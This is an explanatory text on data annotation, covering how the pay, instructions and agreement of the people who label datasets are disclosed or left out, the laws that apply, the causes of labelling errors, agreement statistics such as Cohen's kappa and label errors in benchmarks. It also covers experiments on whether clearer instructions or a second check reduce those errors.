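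Outside researchers supply some of the information that companies leave out. Fairwork (2025), a research project that rates working conditions, assessed Appen's annotation centre in Imus, in the Philippines, using a survey of the workforce, 14 long interviews and evidence from managers. It gave Appen 4 points out of 10. Appen reports a workforce of more than a million, and a study of one centre cannot represent most of them. Buyers also cannot tell from the score which labels came from Imus.

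### Forms for recording the facts

The best-known form for recording this information is the datasheet, which Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021) and modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. Dataset makers answer questions about why they created the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and labelled the data, and what people should use it for. One question covers who took part in the collection, such as students, crowd workers or contractors, and how much they earned. Another covers known errors and noise. But a maker could answer every question without publishing the annotators' instructions or how often they agreed.

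Díaz and colleagues wrote *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) to fill this gap. Their questions follow a labelling project from start to finish:

- Which parts of the task are subjective, and what exact instructions did annotators receive?
- Whose perspectives should the labels include, and how did the requester find those people?
- Which platform did the requester use, how could annotators communicate with the requester, and what did they earn?
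- How did the requester judge quality, and how do individual answers relate to the final labels?
- Could the right labels change over time, and can annotators withdraw their answers?

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, has published a transparency template for companies that buy labels. The template covers a company's general approach to its suppliers and their workers. It follows the organisation's sourcing guidelines, which Google summarised in five steps: paying everyone above the local living wage, running a pilot, choosing suitable workers, giving them verified instructions, and setting up regular communication with them. A company could describe all of this well without disclosing the instructions or agreement rate for a particular dataset to its users.

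Here is a short record for Harbour Comments, an invented dataset of 8,000 comments from a local news site. The record draws on the questions in CrowdWorkSheets and adds some about working conditions.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What are the labels for? | Training a filter that sends threatening comments to a moderator |
| Who were the annotators? | 40 people from an online platform, all fluent in English and living in Ireland; the requester did not require moderation experience |
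| What did they know about the purpose? | That the labels would train a moderation filter, but not for which website |
| What were the instructions? | Four pages, published with the data; the requester added a rule on sarcasm after the first 2,000 comments and did not relabel those |
| What training did they have? | 20 practice comments, then a test that 40 of 46 people passed |
| What were the pay and pace? | €2.50 for 40 comments, which took ten minutes on average, or €15 an hour |
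| Could they ask questions? | Yes; the requester answered 31 messages, usually within a day |
| What happened to poor work? | The requester paid for every batch and removed none of the answers |
| How many people labelled each comment? | Three, working separately |
| How often did they agree? | All three agreed on 6,160 comments (77%) |
| How did the requester choose the final label? | By majority vote; the file also keeps the separate answers, under random worker numbers |
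| How accurate are the labels? | An experienced moderator relabelled 400 random comments and disagreed with 36 of the final labels (9%) |

With one page like this, the news website could relabel the first 2,000 comments under the new sarcasm rule and recheck the 1,840 on which the annotators disagreed. If the moderator's judgments are right, the whole file should contain roughly 720 wrong labels.

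Complete records of this kind can't be common in NLP. A full CrowdWorkSheet includes the instructions and an account of how individual answers became final labels. Kunilovskaya and colleagues audited papers from 2022–2025 and found usable instructions for 40% of tasks and an explanation of how researchers resolved disagreements for 24%. So at most about a quarter of the task descriptions could have met that standard, unless researchers published a CrowdWorkSheet separately or used a single annotator and had no disagreements to resolve.

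AI developers can adopt labelling guidelines without disclosing details about their annotators. Google told Stanford CRFM that it had worked with the Partnership on AI on its labelling practices, piloted the new policies and rolled them out across the company. But it did not disclose annotators' pay rates, countries or instructions for the model that CRFM's index assessed.

### Where does the law stop?

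Article 10 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating the labels themselves. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to follow suitable practices for preparing data, including "annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation". They must look for biases and make their datasets as free of errors as possible for the intended purpose. Their technical documentation must describe the labelling procedures where relevant.

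Regulators can demand that documentation, but the public has no right to see it. Article 10 also does not require providers to record who the annotators were, how much training they had or what they earned. A provider could describe a three-vote procedure in detail and omit that each voter had five seconds. The article does not apply directly to driving systems in cars, which the EU regulates through separate vehicle rules.

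Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A provider might therefore not yet have to keep these records.

The Act has a separate rule for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Since August 2025, developers that release a new general-purpose model in the EU have had to publish a summary of its training content. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The Commission's template for the summary covers every stage of training and has sections for public datasets, private datasets, crawled web pages, user data, synthetic data and other sources. A developer might mention its preference labels in these sections, but the template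 has no field for the number of annotators, their instructions, their pay or how often they agreed.

California's law AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training data, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they bought or licensed them, and how they cleaned or modified them. For labelled datasets, they must also describe the types of labels, such as "safe" and "unsafe". The law does not require them to disclose who the annotators were, including where they live or what they do for a living.

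The EU's Platform Work Directive covers workers but not label quality. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Platforms must tell workers about the automated systems that monitor or make decisions about them, and explain decisions such as suspending an account. They must also give workers a private way to contact each other. That could matter to any workers in the EU on a project like Mercor's Nova, where the company switched off direct messages.

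Platforms must also give authorities and workers' representatives information about the number of workers and their usual conditions. This information doesn't go to the people who use the labels. The directive applies to work done in the EU, wherever the platform is based, so it doesn't protect an annotator in Kenya or the Philippines whose labels train a European product.

A company could comply with all four sets of rules without telling a data user who made the labels or how often they agreed.

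### Should they have to disclose more?

Privacy is a serious objection to detailed disclosure when the group of annotators is small. Kunilovskaya and colleagues present a 2023 paper by Haber and colleagues, on online attacks in Singapore, as an example of thorough reporting. Its 14 annotators, recruited through Upwork, labelled 15,000 comments. The paper reports that all three annotators of a comment agreed on whether it contained an attack only 49.4% of the time, so a two-to-one vote decided the rest. It also reports that one annotator identified as Javanese, one as Minang and one as being from Flores. In a group of 14, a colleague might be able to identify them from these details.

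Haber and colleagues could have merged the rare categories and kept the agreement figures, which don't identify anyone. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend that papers on subjective tasks report relevant background such as age, gender and political orientation, but they warn against pressing researchers to collect sensitive data unnecessarily. That warning matters more on a crowd platform, where workers may fear losing the job if they refuse to answer. Requesters can usually publish the instructions, training and number of labels per item without asking annotators anything personal.

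Companies also want to protect trade secrets and security. Google argues that detailed reporting on training data gives attackers "a roadmap" to reconstruct or manipulate it. This is a fair reason to withhold some information, such as which supplier provided the preference labels, since an attacker could try to get hired there. An average hourly wage, or the fact that two annotators agreed 70% of the time, seems much less useful to an attacker.

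Labelling instructions are harder to disclose because they reveal what a developer is trying to teach its model, though companies already publish a good deal about that. In the 2025 index, they averaged 67% on the indicators for model behaviour policy, which include permitted and prohibited behaviours. A developer could publish its general labelling rules and withhold examples that would help someone get around its safeguards.

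Cost is a weaker objection to disclosure when the requester runs the project directly, because they already have the instructions, the pay rate and the number of annotators and only need to write them down. Recovering these facts later is expensive. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimate that their manual work on 72 tasks cost about €6,300 in staff time, or almost €90 a task, including double-checking. Measuring agreement or accuracy costs more than reporting pay, because somebody has to label items again.

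For a large developer, the main work of disclosure is probably collecting answers from suppliers and having lawyers approve them. One company that declined to take part in the 2025 index said its team was too busy to prepare a report. A buyer could reduce this work with a contract that requires the annotation company to deliver this information with the labels.

People may still fill in the forms and change nothing. The slower progress after the NLP checklist makes this a reasonable worry, and a question such as "Did you train your annotators?" is easy to answer with a quick yes. A form that requires requesters to include the test and report how many people failed it is harder to answer with a stock phrase, though they could still lie.

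Outside scrutiny sometimes leads a company to change its practices. Sama, an annotation company with sites in Kenya and Uganda, invited Fairwork to assess it in 2023 and at first received no points. Its score rose to 5 out of 10 after it supplied more evidence and made 24 changes to its policies and practices (Fairwork, 2025). Some of that gain may reflect better documentation of what Sama already did. But Fairwork could interview workers as well as read the company's policies, which someone with only a completed datasheet cannot do.

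## What mistakes do annotators make, and how are they measured?

The requester can use the moderator's check of the invented Harbour Comments dataset to estimate how many labels are wrong, but can't tell from it what to do about them. An annotator may have clicked the wrong button on one comment and misunderstood the word "threat" on another. Two experienced moderators might also disagree about a third. More training would help with the misunderstanding but probably not with the other two problems.

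### Errors and honest disagreement

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) separates errors from honest disagreement by why the annotator chose a label. A label is an error if the annotator chose it for an invalid reason, such as carelessness, a misunderstood instruction or an interface fault. If two annotators understand the task, pay attention and still differ, neither has made an error. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) treats such disagreement on subjective tasks as information worth keeping.

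The finished labels look the same in both cases, so Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (*VariErr NLI*, 2024) asked annotators for their reasons. Four annotators read 500 pairs of short texts and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label and explained each choice in a sentence. At least a month later, the same four judged all the explanations without seeing who had written them. The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had chosen it rejected their own explanation.

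For one pair of texts about Jesuits in Asia, an annotator marked the second text as following from the first, but gave an unrelated explanation about a speaker who doesn't understand. The annotator may have meant it for another item. All four annotators rejected it in the second round.

The researchers found at least one such error in 188 of the 500 items (37.6%). Even without the errors, the items had an average of 1.5 acceptable labels each. The error rate is probably higher than usual because the items came from a collection on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Some annotators may also have changed their minds after reading a colleague's explanation, which isn't quite the same as finding a mistake. The method is also slow, taking each annotator about 41 hours for the 500 items, or five minutes per item.

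Annotators often disagree on preference labels for reasons other than error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites an analysis of two preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

### What causes the errors?

Pandey, Purohit and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems*, borrow psychology's distinction between slips and mistakes. A slip is a wrong answer from someone who knows the right one, while a mistake, in this narrow sense, comes from not knowing it. Training can prevent mistakes but is unlikely to prevent slips.

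The table divides the causes further. The clues are only a starting point, since two causes can leave similar patterns.

| Cause | Likely trace in the data | Remedy that could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Slip from fatigue or haste | Scattered errors that the annotator doesn't repeat on similar items | Shorter sessions; a second annotator |
| Misread instructions | One annotator makes the same error throughout | Practice items with feedback; relabelling that person's work |
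| Instructions that don't settle the case | Annotators split on one kind of item, often each in a consistent way | A new rule, then relabelling the affected items |
| Missing expertise | Errors between look-alike categories, sometimes with high agreement | Specialists or good reference material |
| Order or suggestion | Labels vary with an item's position, the order of questions or the suggested answer | Random order; some labels collected without suggestions |
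| Deliberate low effort | The same answer every time, random answers or implausible speed | Gold questions; removing that account's work |
| Honest disagreement | The split remains after careful annotators reconsider | Keeping the separate answers |

Even a careful requester can't foresee every awkward case. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel et al., 2026) describes relabelling 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a dataset researchers have used since 2012 to compare image classifiers. The team trained seven annotators and expected to be able to write reliable guidelines in advance, using earlier studies of the dataset's faults. But the annotators kept finding new problems, such as whether a toy gun is a toy or a gun, and whether a face in a mirror counts as a face. The team had first asked them to label every visible object, which made the labels depend on how far each person zoomed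 in. It then limited the rule to objects that stand out at first sight.

Missing expertise is harder to notice because a wrong answer can look obviously right. One ImageNet photograph was labelled "Saharan horned viper", but the snake was a sidewinder, which the team confirmed by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The two snakes look almost identical to a non-expert, so ten untrained annotators could all have approved the old label.

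Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias in the Loop* that crowd workers caught far fewer errors when recognising them required knowledge of the rules. In the experiment, 2,784 workers saw tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had planted the errors. Workers caught 82% of errors in which the figure had the wrong digits and about 77% of those in which it came from the wrong year or category, but just 31% of those they could recognise only by understanding the definitions in the instructions. Most workers were evidently paying attention, so telling them to be more careful would probably have done little to help them catch the third kind.

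Deliberate low effort is easier to spot in written answers than in labels. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers about collecting free-text answers from crowds, and 44% said they had seen workers use language models. They mostly recognised it from the writing style or very fast completion. A label such as "safe" has no writing style, so only speed is left to check, and it is a weak clue. In the emissions experiment, the simple correlation between a worker's total time and accuracy was close to zero, although a fuller statistical model linked more time with better work.

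### Does the order of items matter?

Pandey and colleagues tested whether annotators make more errors on a category they haven't seen for a while. They asked crowd workers to sort short sequences of tweets about hurricanes into categories such as damage, rescue efforts and affected people. Three tweets in each sequence were about affected people. In one version, two came early and the third came at the end, after a long run of other tweets. The researchers rotated the three tweets through the three positions so that one unusually hard tweet wouldn't decide the result.

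Workers mislabelled the first of the three positions 32% of the time, the second 18% and the last 48%. The error rate for the last position differed significantly from that for the first two (p = 0.03).

Fatigue could also explain this, instead of forgetting, because the long gap put the last tweet at the end of the task. The second version of the experiment provides some evidence against fatigue, because workers mislabelled the last of three evenly spaced tweets only 18% of the time, although it also came late. That version was meant to show annotators learning a category from repeated examples, but the error rates of 13%, 25% and 18% were inconclusive (p = 0.07).

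The two results are based on 44 and 38 responses. The reference labels came from earlier crowd workers, so some answers counted as errors may have been correct. The experiment is a reason to avoid long gaps between examples of a rare category, but it can't establish how many errors this would prevent.

The rarity of a target can also cause errors. In laboratory searches where at most 10% of images contain the target, untrained observers can miss 40% or more of the targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes this effect as stubborn.

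When targets are rare, telling annotators whether each answer was right seems to make them miss more of those targets. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, analysed the answers of 803 people who used an app to judge whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. Melanomas made up either 20% or 50% of each block of 80 images. With feedback after each answer, people in the 20% blocks became more reluctant to report a melanoma, missed more of them, and carried this caution into the next block. Without feedback, the rarity of melanomas had no significant effect. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* reports that experts and novices looking for abnormal blood cells also adjusted to the target's frequency only when they received feedback. A requester who gives annotators instant feedback on practice items, very few of which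 are harmful, might therefore teach them to answer "safe" too readily.

The order of the questions can also change labels. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) reports an earlier study in which Beck and colleagues asked annotators whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. The annotators marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. Inspecting individual labels would not reveal this effect, because either answer to a borderline tweet looks reasonable. Randomising the order lets a requester measure the effect and stops it from pushing the whole dataset in one direction.

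### Suggested answers

Many requesters now show annotators a label proposed by a language model and ask them to check it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 crowd workers who tagged excerpts from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Only some of the workers saw a model's suggestions. The suggestions didn't save time. On the main dataset, workers took 54 seconds per excerpt without them and between 66 and 91 seconds with them, though part of the difference came from an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful.

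Workers adopted the models' suggestions so often that the overall distribution of labels changed. When the researchers used these labels to score the models, measured performance rose. The test was partly circular because the models had influenced the labels used to score them. To detect this, a requester needs a comparison group that labels the same items without suggestions.

### Accuracy and the confusion matrix

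If reference labels exist, the simplest measure of an annotator's work is accuracy, the share of labels that match the reference. A confusion matrix breaks the result down by the type of error. Suppose an annotator has judged 1,000 messages and an expert has supplied the reference labels:

| | Reference: unsafe | Reference: safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Annotator: unsafe** | 24 | 21 |
| **Annotator: safe** | 16 | 939 |

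The annotator matched the reference on 963 of 1,000 messages (24 unsafe and 939 safe), an accuracy of 96.3%, but missed 16 of the 40 unsafe messages, or 40%. Marking every message safe without reading any would give an accuracy of 96%.

With more categories, the matrix shows which ones annotators confuse. A large number in the "viper" row and "sidewinder" column suggests that annotators need better reference pictures, while errors spread thinly over the whole table look more like slips.

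### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Requesters have reference labels for only a small part of their data, since otherwise they wouldn't need annotators. They often measure agreement instead. Here two annotators have judged another 1,000 messages:

| | B: safe | B: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A: safe** | 930 | 25 |
| **A: unsafe** | 25 | 20 |

Percentage agreement is the share of items with matching labels: (930 + 20) / 1,000 = 95%. Most of that would have happened anyway. Each annotator said "safe" 95.5% of the time and "unsafe" 4.5% of the time. If they had answered at those rates without reading the messages, their expected agreement would have been

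0.955 × 0.955 + 0.045 × 0.045 = 0.914, or 91.4%.

Cohen's kappa measures how far the annotators got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

= (0.950 − 0.914) / (1 − 0.914) ≈ 0.42.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

Raw agreement is misleading here because harm is rare and easy, safe messages make up most of the total. Of the 70 messages that at least one annotator marked unsafe, both marked only 20 unsafe. If B were replaced by someone who marked everything safe, agreement with A would rise to 95.5% even though that person would detect no harm, while kappa would fall to zero.

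Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on how common each label is. If the two annotators had agreed on 475 safe and 475 unsafe messages and again split 25 and 25 on the rest, their agreement would still be 95%, but kappa would be 0.90. A kappa of 0.42 on rare threats therefore doesn't prove that annotators worked less carefully than those with 0.90 on a balanced set. Publishing the four counts as well is better, because readers can then see how often annotators agreed on the rare label.

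Cohen's kappa compares two annotators who have labelled the same items. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators and allows for missing answers. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can also treat some disagreements as smaller than others, so that ratings of 4 and 5 count as closer than ratings of 1 and 5. For the two annotators above, alpha is also about 0.42.

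In the study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, alpha started at 0.35. It rose to 0.50 when the researchers kept only the labels that the annotators who gave them still accepted, and to 0.69 when they kept only those that most of the other annotators accepted. The last increase is partly automatic, since removing labels that other annotators reject necessarily reduces disagreement.

### Why can annotators agree and still be wrong?

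In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) treat labelling as measurement and separate reliability from validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if the result is correct. Agreement between annotators is evidence only of reliability.

Suppose the requester wants annotators to mark all threats, but A and B both think the rule covers only explicit threats of violence. Both will label "I know where your children go to school" as safe. That message counts among the 930 on which they agree, and if they misread the rule in the same way every time, kappa won't reveal the mistake.

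In a small laboratory test by Pandey and colleagues, three students labelled 800 tweets. Two of them agreed with a kappa of 0.82, while the third had kappas of 0.48 and 0.46 with the other two. The third student may have misunderstood the task, but the other two could equally have shared a misunderstanding. Only a comparison with reference labels could show which happened.

Beck and colleagues warn that agreement may also overstate quality when everyone has seen the same suggested label. The annotators on Volkov's team used a shared table of definitions, which kept their work consistent, but one wrong definition would have affected every photograph in its category. To find such errors, a requester needs an independent person to check a random sample, including items on which everyone agreed.

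### The errors in well-known test sets

In the best-known audit of this kind, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten image, text and sound datasets that researchers used to test models. Not all the labels came from paid annotators; those in Amazon Reviews, for instance, are customers' own star ratings.

Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so the researchers used trained models to flag doubtful labels. They showed each flagged item, or a random sample of the flagged items in the two largest datasets, to five Mechanical Turk workers, and counted the label as an error if fewer than three supported it. About half of the flagged labels were errors. The estimated error rates averaged at least 3.3%, and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.1% for QuickDraw, a set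 of sketches.

The estimated label error rate for ImageNet was about 6%, but this left out any errors that the models hadn't flagged. Experts then examined 1,000 unflagged photographs, one from each category, and judged 16% of the labels to be wrong, which raised the estimate to nearly 20%.

For more than half of the errors in the unflagged photographs, both the original label and another one fitted. Calling these wrong is harsh on an annotator who had to choose one label. If they aren't counted as errors, the experts' judgments imply an error rate of roughly 9% for ImageNet.

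Later work has produced figures between these two. Volkov and colleagues put the share of wrong labels at about 12%. They found that a third of the photographs need more than one label and that 3.8% show nothing from any of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so no annotator could have labelled those correctly. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared their relabelling with one from 2020 and counted 11.1% of the original labels as wrong according to the newer relabelling and 15.7% according to the older one. The two agree on whether a label is right for 86% of photographs, but much of that agreement is expected by chance because most labels are right. Correcting for chance gives a kappa of only about 0.4. ImageNet clearly contains thousands of wrong labels, but careful researchers still disagree about which ones.

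These errors can distort comparisons between models. Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the wrong labels they identified barely changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models. However, ResNet-18 would have overtaken the larger ResNet-50 if the share of correctable errors had been 9% instead of 2.9%. The problem is worse for researchers who build harder tests from the items that models get wrong. Guo found 1,892 ImageNet photographs that all 66 classifiers in one group misclassified, and 61% of those with a clear verdict were mislabelled.

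Label errors matter more as models improve. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) cites a correction of CoNLL-2003, a test of recognising names in text. The correction found about as many errors in the labels as the best models were making. On a test where 5% of the labels are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%. Any model that scores higher must reproduce some of the annotators' errors.

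## Do clearer instructions reduce labelling errors?

Clearer instructions can prevent many errors if they settle the cases that annotators get wrong, but adding more text doesn't always do that. The most direct test is a 2023 experiment, which Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues later extended in *Quality Assured* (2024). The group, led from the German Cancer Research Center, first surveyed people who label images for annotation companies. The 298 who gave usable answers named poor instructions as the main cause of problems in their work, ahead of lapses in concentration (50%) and poor images (45%). They expected both fuller descriptions and pictures to help, but the experiment found a benefit only from pictures.

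### Pictures helped, but longer text alone did not

The annotators had to outline every surgical instrument in still frames from videos of keyhole surgery. There were 156 annotators from four companies and 708 workers from Mechanical Turk. Each person received one of three sets of instructions, all laid out as slides:

- The short text had 168 words on seven slides. It defined a medical instrument and gave examples, such as a scalpel.
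- The longer text had 446 words on ten slides. It added counterexamples, such as bandages and metal clips, and rules for unusual cases, such as writing superimposed on the video.
- The illustrated version had 961 words on 16 slides and added marked-up pictures, including pictures of rare cases.

The four companies and Mechanical Turk each labelled the same 234 frames four times with each of the three sets of instructions, producing 14,040 labelled images (234 × 4 × 3 × 5).

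The researchers compared each outline with a reference outline using the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × shared area / (annotator's area + reference area).

If both outlines cover 1,000 pixels and have 900 in common, the score is 1,800 / 2,000 = 0.9. A perfect match scores 1. An instrument that the annotator missed scores 0, and so does an outline around something that isn't an instrument. The researchers called these zeros severe errors. Counting them separately makes sense, because a slightly loose outline of a scalpel is a much smaller problem than no outline at all.

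The longer text made almost no difference. Compared with the short text, the number of severe errors rose by 0.4% at the median provider, and the median Dice score didn't change. Results varied between providers, from 31.7% fewer severe errors to 14.8% more, but the overall effect wasn't statistically significant.

Severe errors fell at all five providers with the illustrated version compared with the longer text, by a median of 33.9% and a range of 13.6% to 52.3%. The odds of a severe error were 0.37 times those with the short text (credible interval 0.28 to 0.50). Odds are the chance of an error divided by the chance of no error, so an annotator with a 20% chance of a severe error on an image with the short text would have about an 8.5% chance with the illustrated version.

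The pictures mainly helped annotators recognise what to outline, especially in difficult images with poor light or crossing instruments. Once annotators had found an instrument, the pictures did not significantly improve their outlines. The difficulty of recognising instruments may also explain why the longer text failed. Someone who has never seen a trocar, the tube through which surgeons pass other instruments, can read a careful description and still not recognise one.

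The comparison has some weaknesses. The illustrated version also had more than twice as many words as the longer text, although many of them repeated a definition next to a new picture. Every provider worked through the three versions in the same order, with new annotators and at least ten days between rounds. A change in the available workforce could therefore have affected the results, though it is unlikely to explain an improvement at all five providers. The researchers also refused to answer questions about the instructions, which kept the comparison fair, but in an ordinary project a requester might have explained an unclear sentence when asked.

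The experiment covered only one kind of image. A few extra sentences of instructions might help more when annotators recognise the objects but don't know which ones the requester wants labelled.

People who use medical image data often can't tell what instructions the annotators had. One study examined contests to build the best image-analysis software, registered with a leading medical-imaging society in 2020 and 2021. Organisers had not published the labelling instructions for 76% of the contest tasks where they could have done so.

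### Is a second check a good substitute?

Annotation companies usually have experienced staff check the labels before delivery. In *Quality Assured*, Rädsch and colleagues compared the value of this checking with that of better instructions. The study covers 57,648 labelled images, 924 annotators and 34 checkers. Its comparison of instructions uses the same frames, the same three versions of the instructions and evidently the same workers as the 2023 experiment, so it isn't an independent repeat. The study adds the companies' labels after checking and a further round of labelling.

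The checkers looked at every image and could change any outline. They had the same instructions as the annotators. The table shows the severe error rate at each of the four companies, always in the same order.

| Instructions | Before checking | After checking |
|---|---|---|
| Short text | 18%, 22%, 21%, 18% | 17%, 28%, 19%, 17% |
| Longer text | 20%, 19%, 25%, 12% | 20%, 13%, 17%, 12% |
| Longer text with pictures | 10%, 14%, 16%, 9% | 10%, 11%, 12%, 9% |

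The average error rate was about 12% with pictures and no checking, and about 16% with the longer text and checking. With the short text, checking made almost no improvement on average, and the second company's checkers made the labels worse. This is what one would expect if the checkers were guessing too, because a senior colleague with the same vague rule can only replace one guess with another.

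When annotators had used the longer text, checkers at two of the companies removed about a third of the severe errors, while checkers at the other two removed none. Rädsch and colleagues call the benefits of checking marginal, which seems too dismissive for the two companies where it helped. A requester can't assume that a company's checking works, and should therefore ask for labels from before and after the check on a sample with reference labels. The number of corrections is a poor guide to quality. The first company's checkers changed about one image in three and the fourth company's about one in ten, but the fourth company had fewer severe errors with both the longer text and the illustrated version.

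In the additional round, the companies used the illustrated instructions to label all 4,050 frames in the collection. Checking was more likely to improve an image's labels if the instruments were too dark, crossed each other or were partly hidden. A requester with a limited budget could have only those images checked.

Good instructions also cost less than checking, because the requester writes them once, while a company has to pay to check every image. Rädsch and colleagues recommend improving the instructions first and then adding checks.

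### Companies and crowd workers

The companies did much better than Mechanical Turk whichever instructions they used. With the short text, the median company made 307 severe errors and the Mechanical Turk workers made 549 on the same frames. Their median Dice scores were 0.93 and 0.67, respectively. In the statistical model, a company annotator's odds of making a severe error were 0.09 times those of a Mechanical Turk worker under the same conditions.

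About 20% of the images from Mechanical Turk were spam (deliberately worthless outlines submitted for the fee), while the companies delivered none. This happened even though the researchers had admitted only Mechanical Turk workers with at least 5,000 accepted tasks and an acceptance rate of 98%, a much stricter filter than most studies use. Even with checking included, the companies charged between 24.5% and 81.5% of what the same work cost on Mechanical Turk.

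Pictures reduced severe errors by 13.6% on Mechanical Turk and by a median of 34.4% at the companies. Spam probably accounts for some of the difference, since pictures can't help annotators who aren't trying.

But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of employing people in an office. Each company annotator labelled 72 images and each Mechanical Turk worker only four, so the company annotators had far more practice. The two groups also used different drawing tools, and the researchers chose companies with good track records. The results are a strong reason to get a quote from an annotation company, but they don't show that every company would outperform every crowd.

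### Asking workers to find the gaps first

To write a useful rule or choose a useful picture, a requester has to know which cases will confuse people. Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021), in *In Search of Ambiguity*, had workers look for these cases before labelling began. Their procedure has three stages:

1. Find. Workers read the draft instruction, such as "Is there a dog in this image?", and search the web for pictures that it doesn't settle. They give each picture a short tag, such as "toy dog".
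2. Resolve. The requester goes through the pictures and clicks to mark each useful one as a yes or a no.
3. Label. Other workers do the real task, with the chosen cases and their answers added to the instructions.

The requester can label a small sample first and repeat the first two stages if the results are poor.

Workers found cases that the researchers had not thought of. One submitted an image of a Chihuahua tagged "toy dog", and the researchers learned that this is a standard name for small breeds. Another submitted a photograph of a man, which looked like spam until the researchers recognised him as the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter.

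Workers found more valid examples of ambiguity when they could see what others had already found. Of their 15 pictures, 14 were valid, compared with nine of 15 from workers who searched alone. The number that seemed useful for the instructions was similar, with five from workers who could see others' finds and four from those who couldn't. Sorting through 15 submissions to find five useful ones isn't much work for the requester.

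Pradhan and colleagues then tested whether the cases improved the labels. They used 40 images and three questions about dogs. Each question had two meanings, which made six tasks. For each version of the instructions, nine workers judged each image. The table gives the average accuracy over the six tasks, except in the last two columns, which come from a single task. In that task, the requester wanted an animal-avoidance system to count wolves and foxes as dogs, but not statues.

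| Added to the instructions | Average, six tasks | Wolves, foxes and similar animals | Statues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 37.0% | 18.5% |
| Randomly chosen examples | 78.1% | 14.8% | 29.6% |
| Pictures of ambiguous cases | 85.8% | 44.4% | 92.6% |
| Tags for ambiguous cases | 89.3% | 74.1% | 88.9% |
| Both pictures and tags | 88.6% | 48.1% | 77.8% |

Ambiguous examples did better than random ones on five of the six tasks when workers saw only pictures, and on all six when they saw only tags. Workers could also apply a decision about one example to cases they hadn't seen. On the animal-avoidance task, they saw that a robot dog didn't count but had no example of a stuffed toy. Their accuracy on stuffed toys still rose from 22% to 100% with pictures or tags.

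These gains are probably larger than a requester would get in an ordinary project. The researchers filled the 40-image set with awkward cases, some of which came from the same kind of search that supplied the examples. There would be less to improve in a collection of mostly obvious dogs and aeroplanes.

Short tags worked slightly better than pictures here, although pictures were what helped in the surgical experiment. A few words are enough to tell workers whether a statue of a dog counts, because everyone knows what one looks like, but few people know what a trocar looks like, so a picture is more useful there. A single picture can also leave the rule unclear, since a worker who sees one rejected statue may wonder whether all statues are excluded or only that one. The small difference between tags alone and tags with pictures isn't good evidence that pictures do harm, because the combination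 did better on two of the six tasks.

### Letting disagreement reveal the gaps

Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017), in *Revolt*, proposed a procedure that starts with the real items instead of a web search. They argued that writing complete instructions in advance is often impractical even for simple concepts. Screening out bad workers doesn't solve this problem, and can lead requesters to reject honest work from people who read an unclear rule differently.

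In Revolt, several workers label the same items, then explain their choices where they disagree. They read each other's explanations and sort the disputed items into groups, and the requester decides which label each group should have. If workers disagreed about people on electric scooters, for example, the requester could label all the scooter riders with one decision.

The researchers found that this produced high-quality labels without detailed instructions, but cost more than ordinary crowdsourcing. The groups can save money later, because a requester who changes the definition can relabel a whole group without hiring anyone again. For example, a team that had counted scooter riders as vehicles could quickly switch them to pedestrians.

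The sorting and the requester's decision matter more than the explanations. According to Pradhan and colleagues, the Revolt experiments showed that just asking workers to justify their answers didn't improve accuracy. They also describe a method by Drapeau and colleagues in which workers reconsider an answer after reading an argument for the opposite one. This generally improved accuracy, but spending the same money on more labels improved it more.

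In the dog study, however, even nine labels per image couldn't correct a misreading that most workers shared. With randomly chosen examples, workers were right about ambiguous images only 41.7% and 42.2% of the time on the two worst tasks, and the majority often chose the wrong answer. Revolt could miss some of these cases, because it covers only items on which workers disagree. The web search is more likely to catch them, because workers have to imagine other readings, but it can miss oddities that exist only in the requester's own data. A requester could run the search first and then check a trial batch for disagreement.

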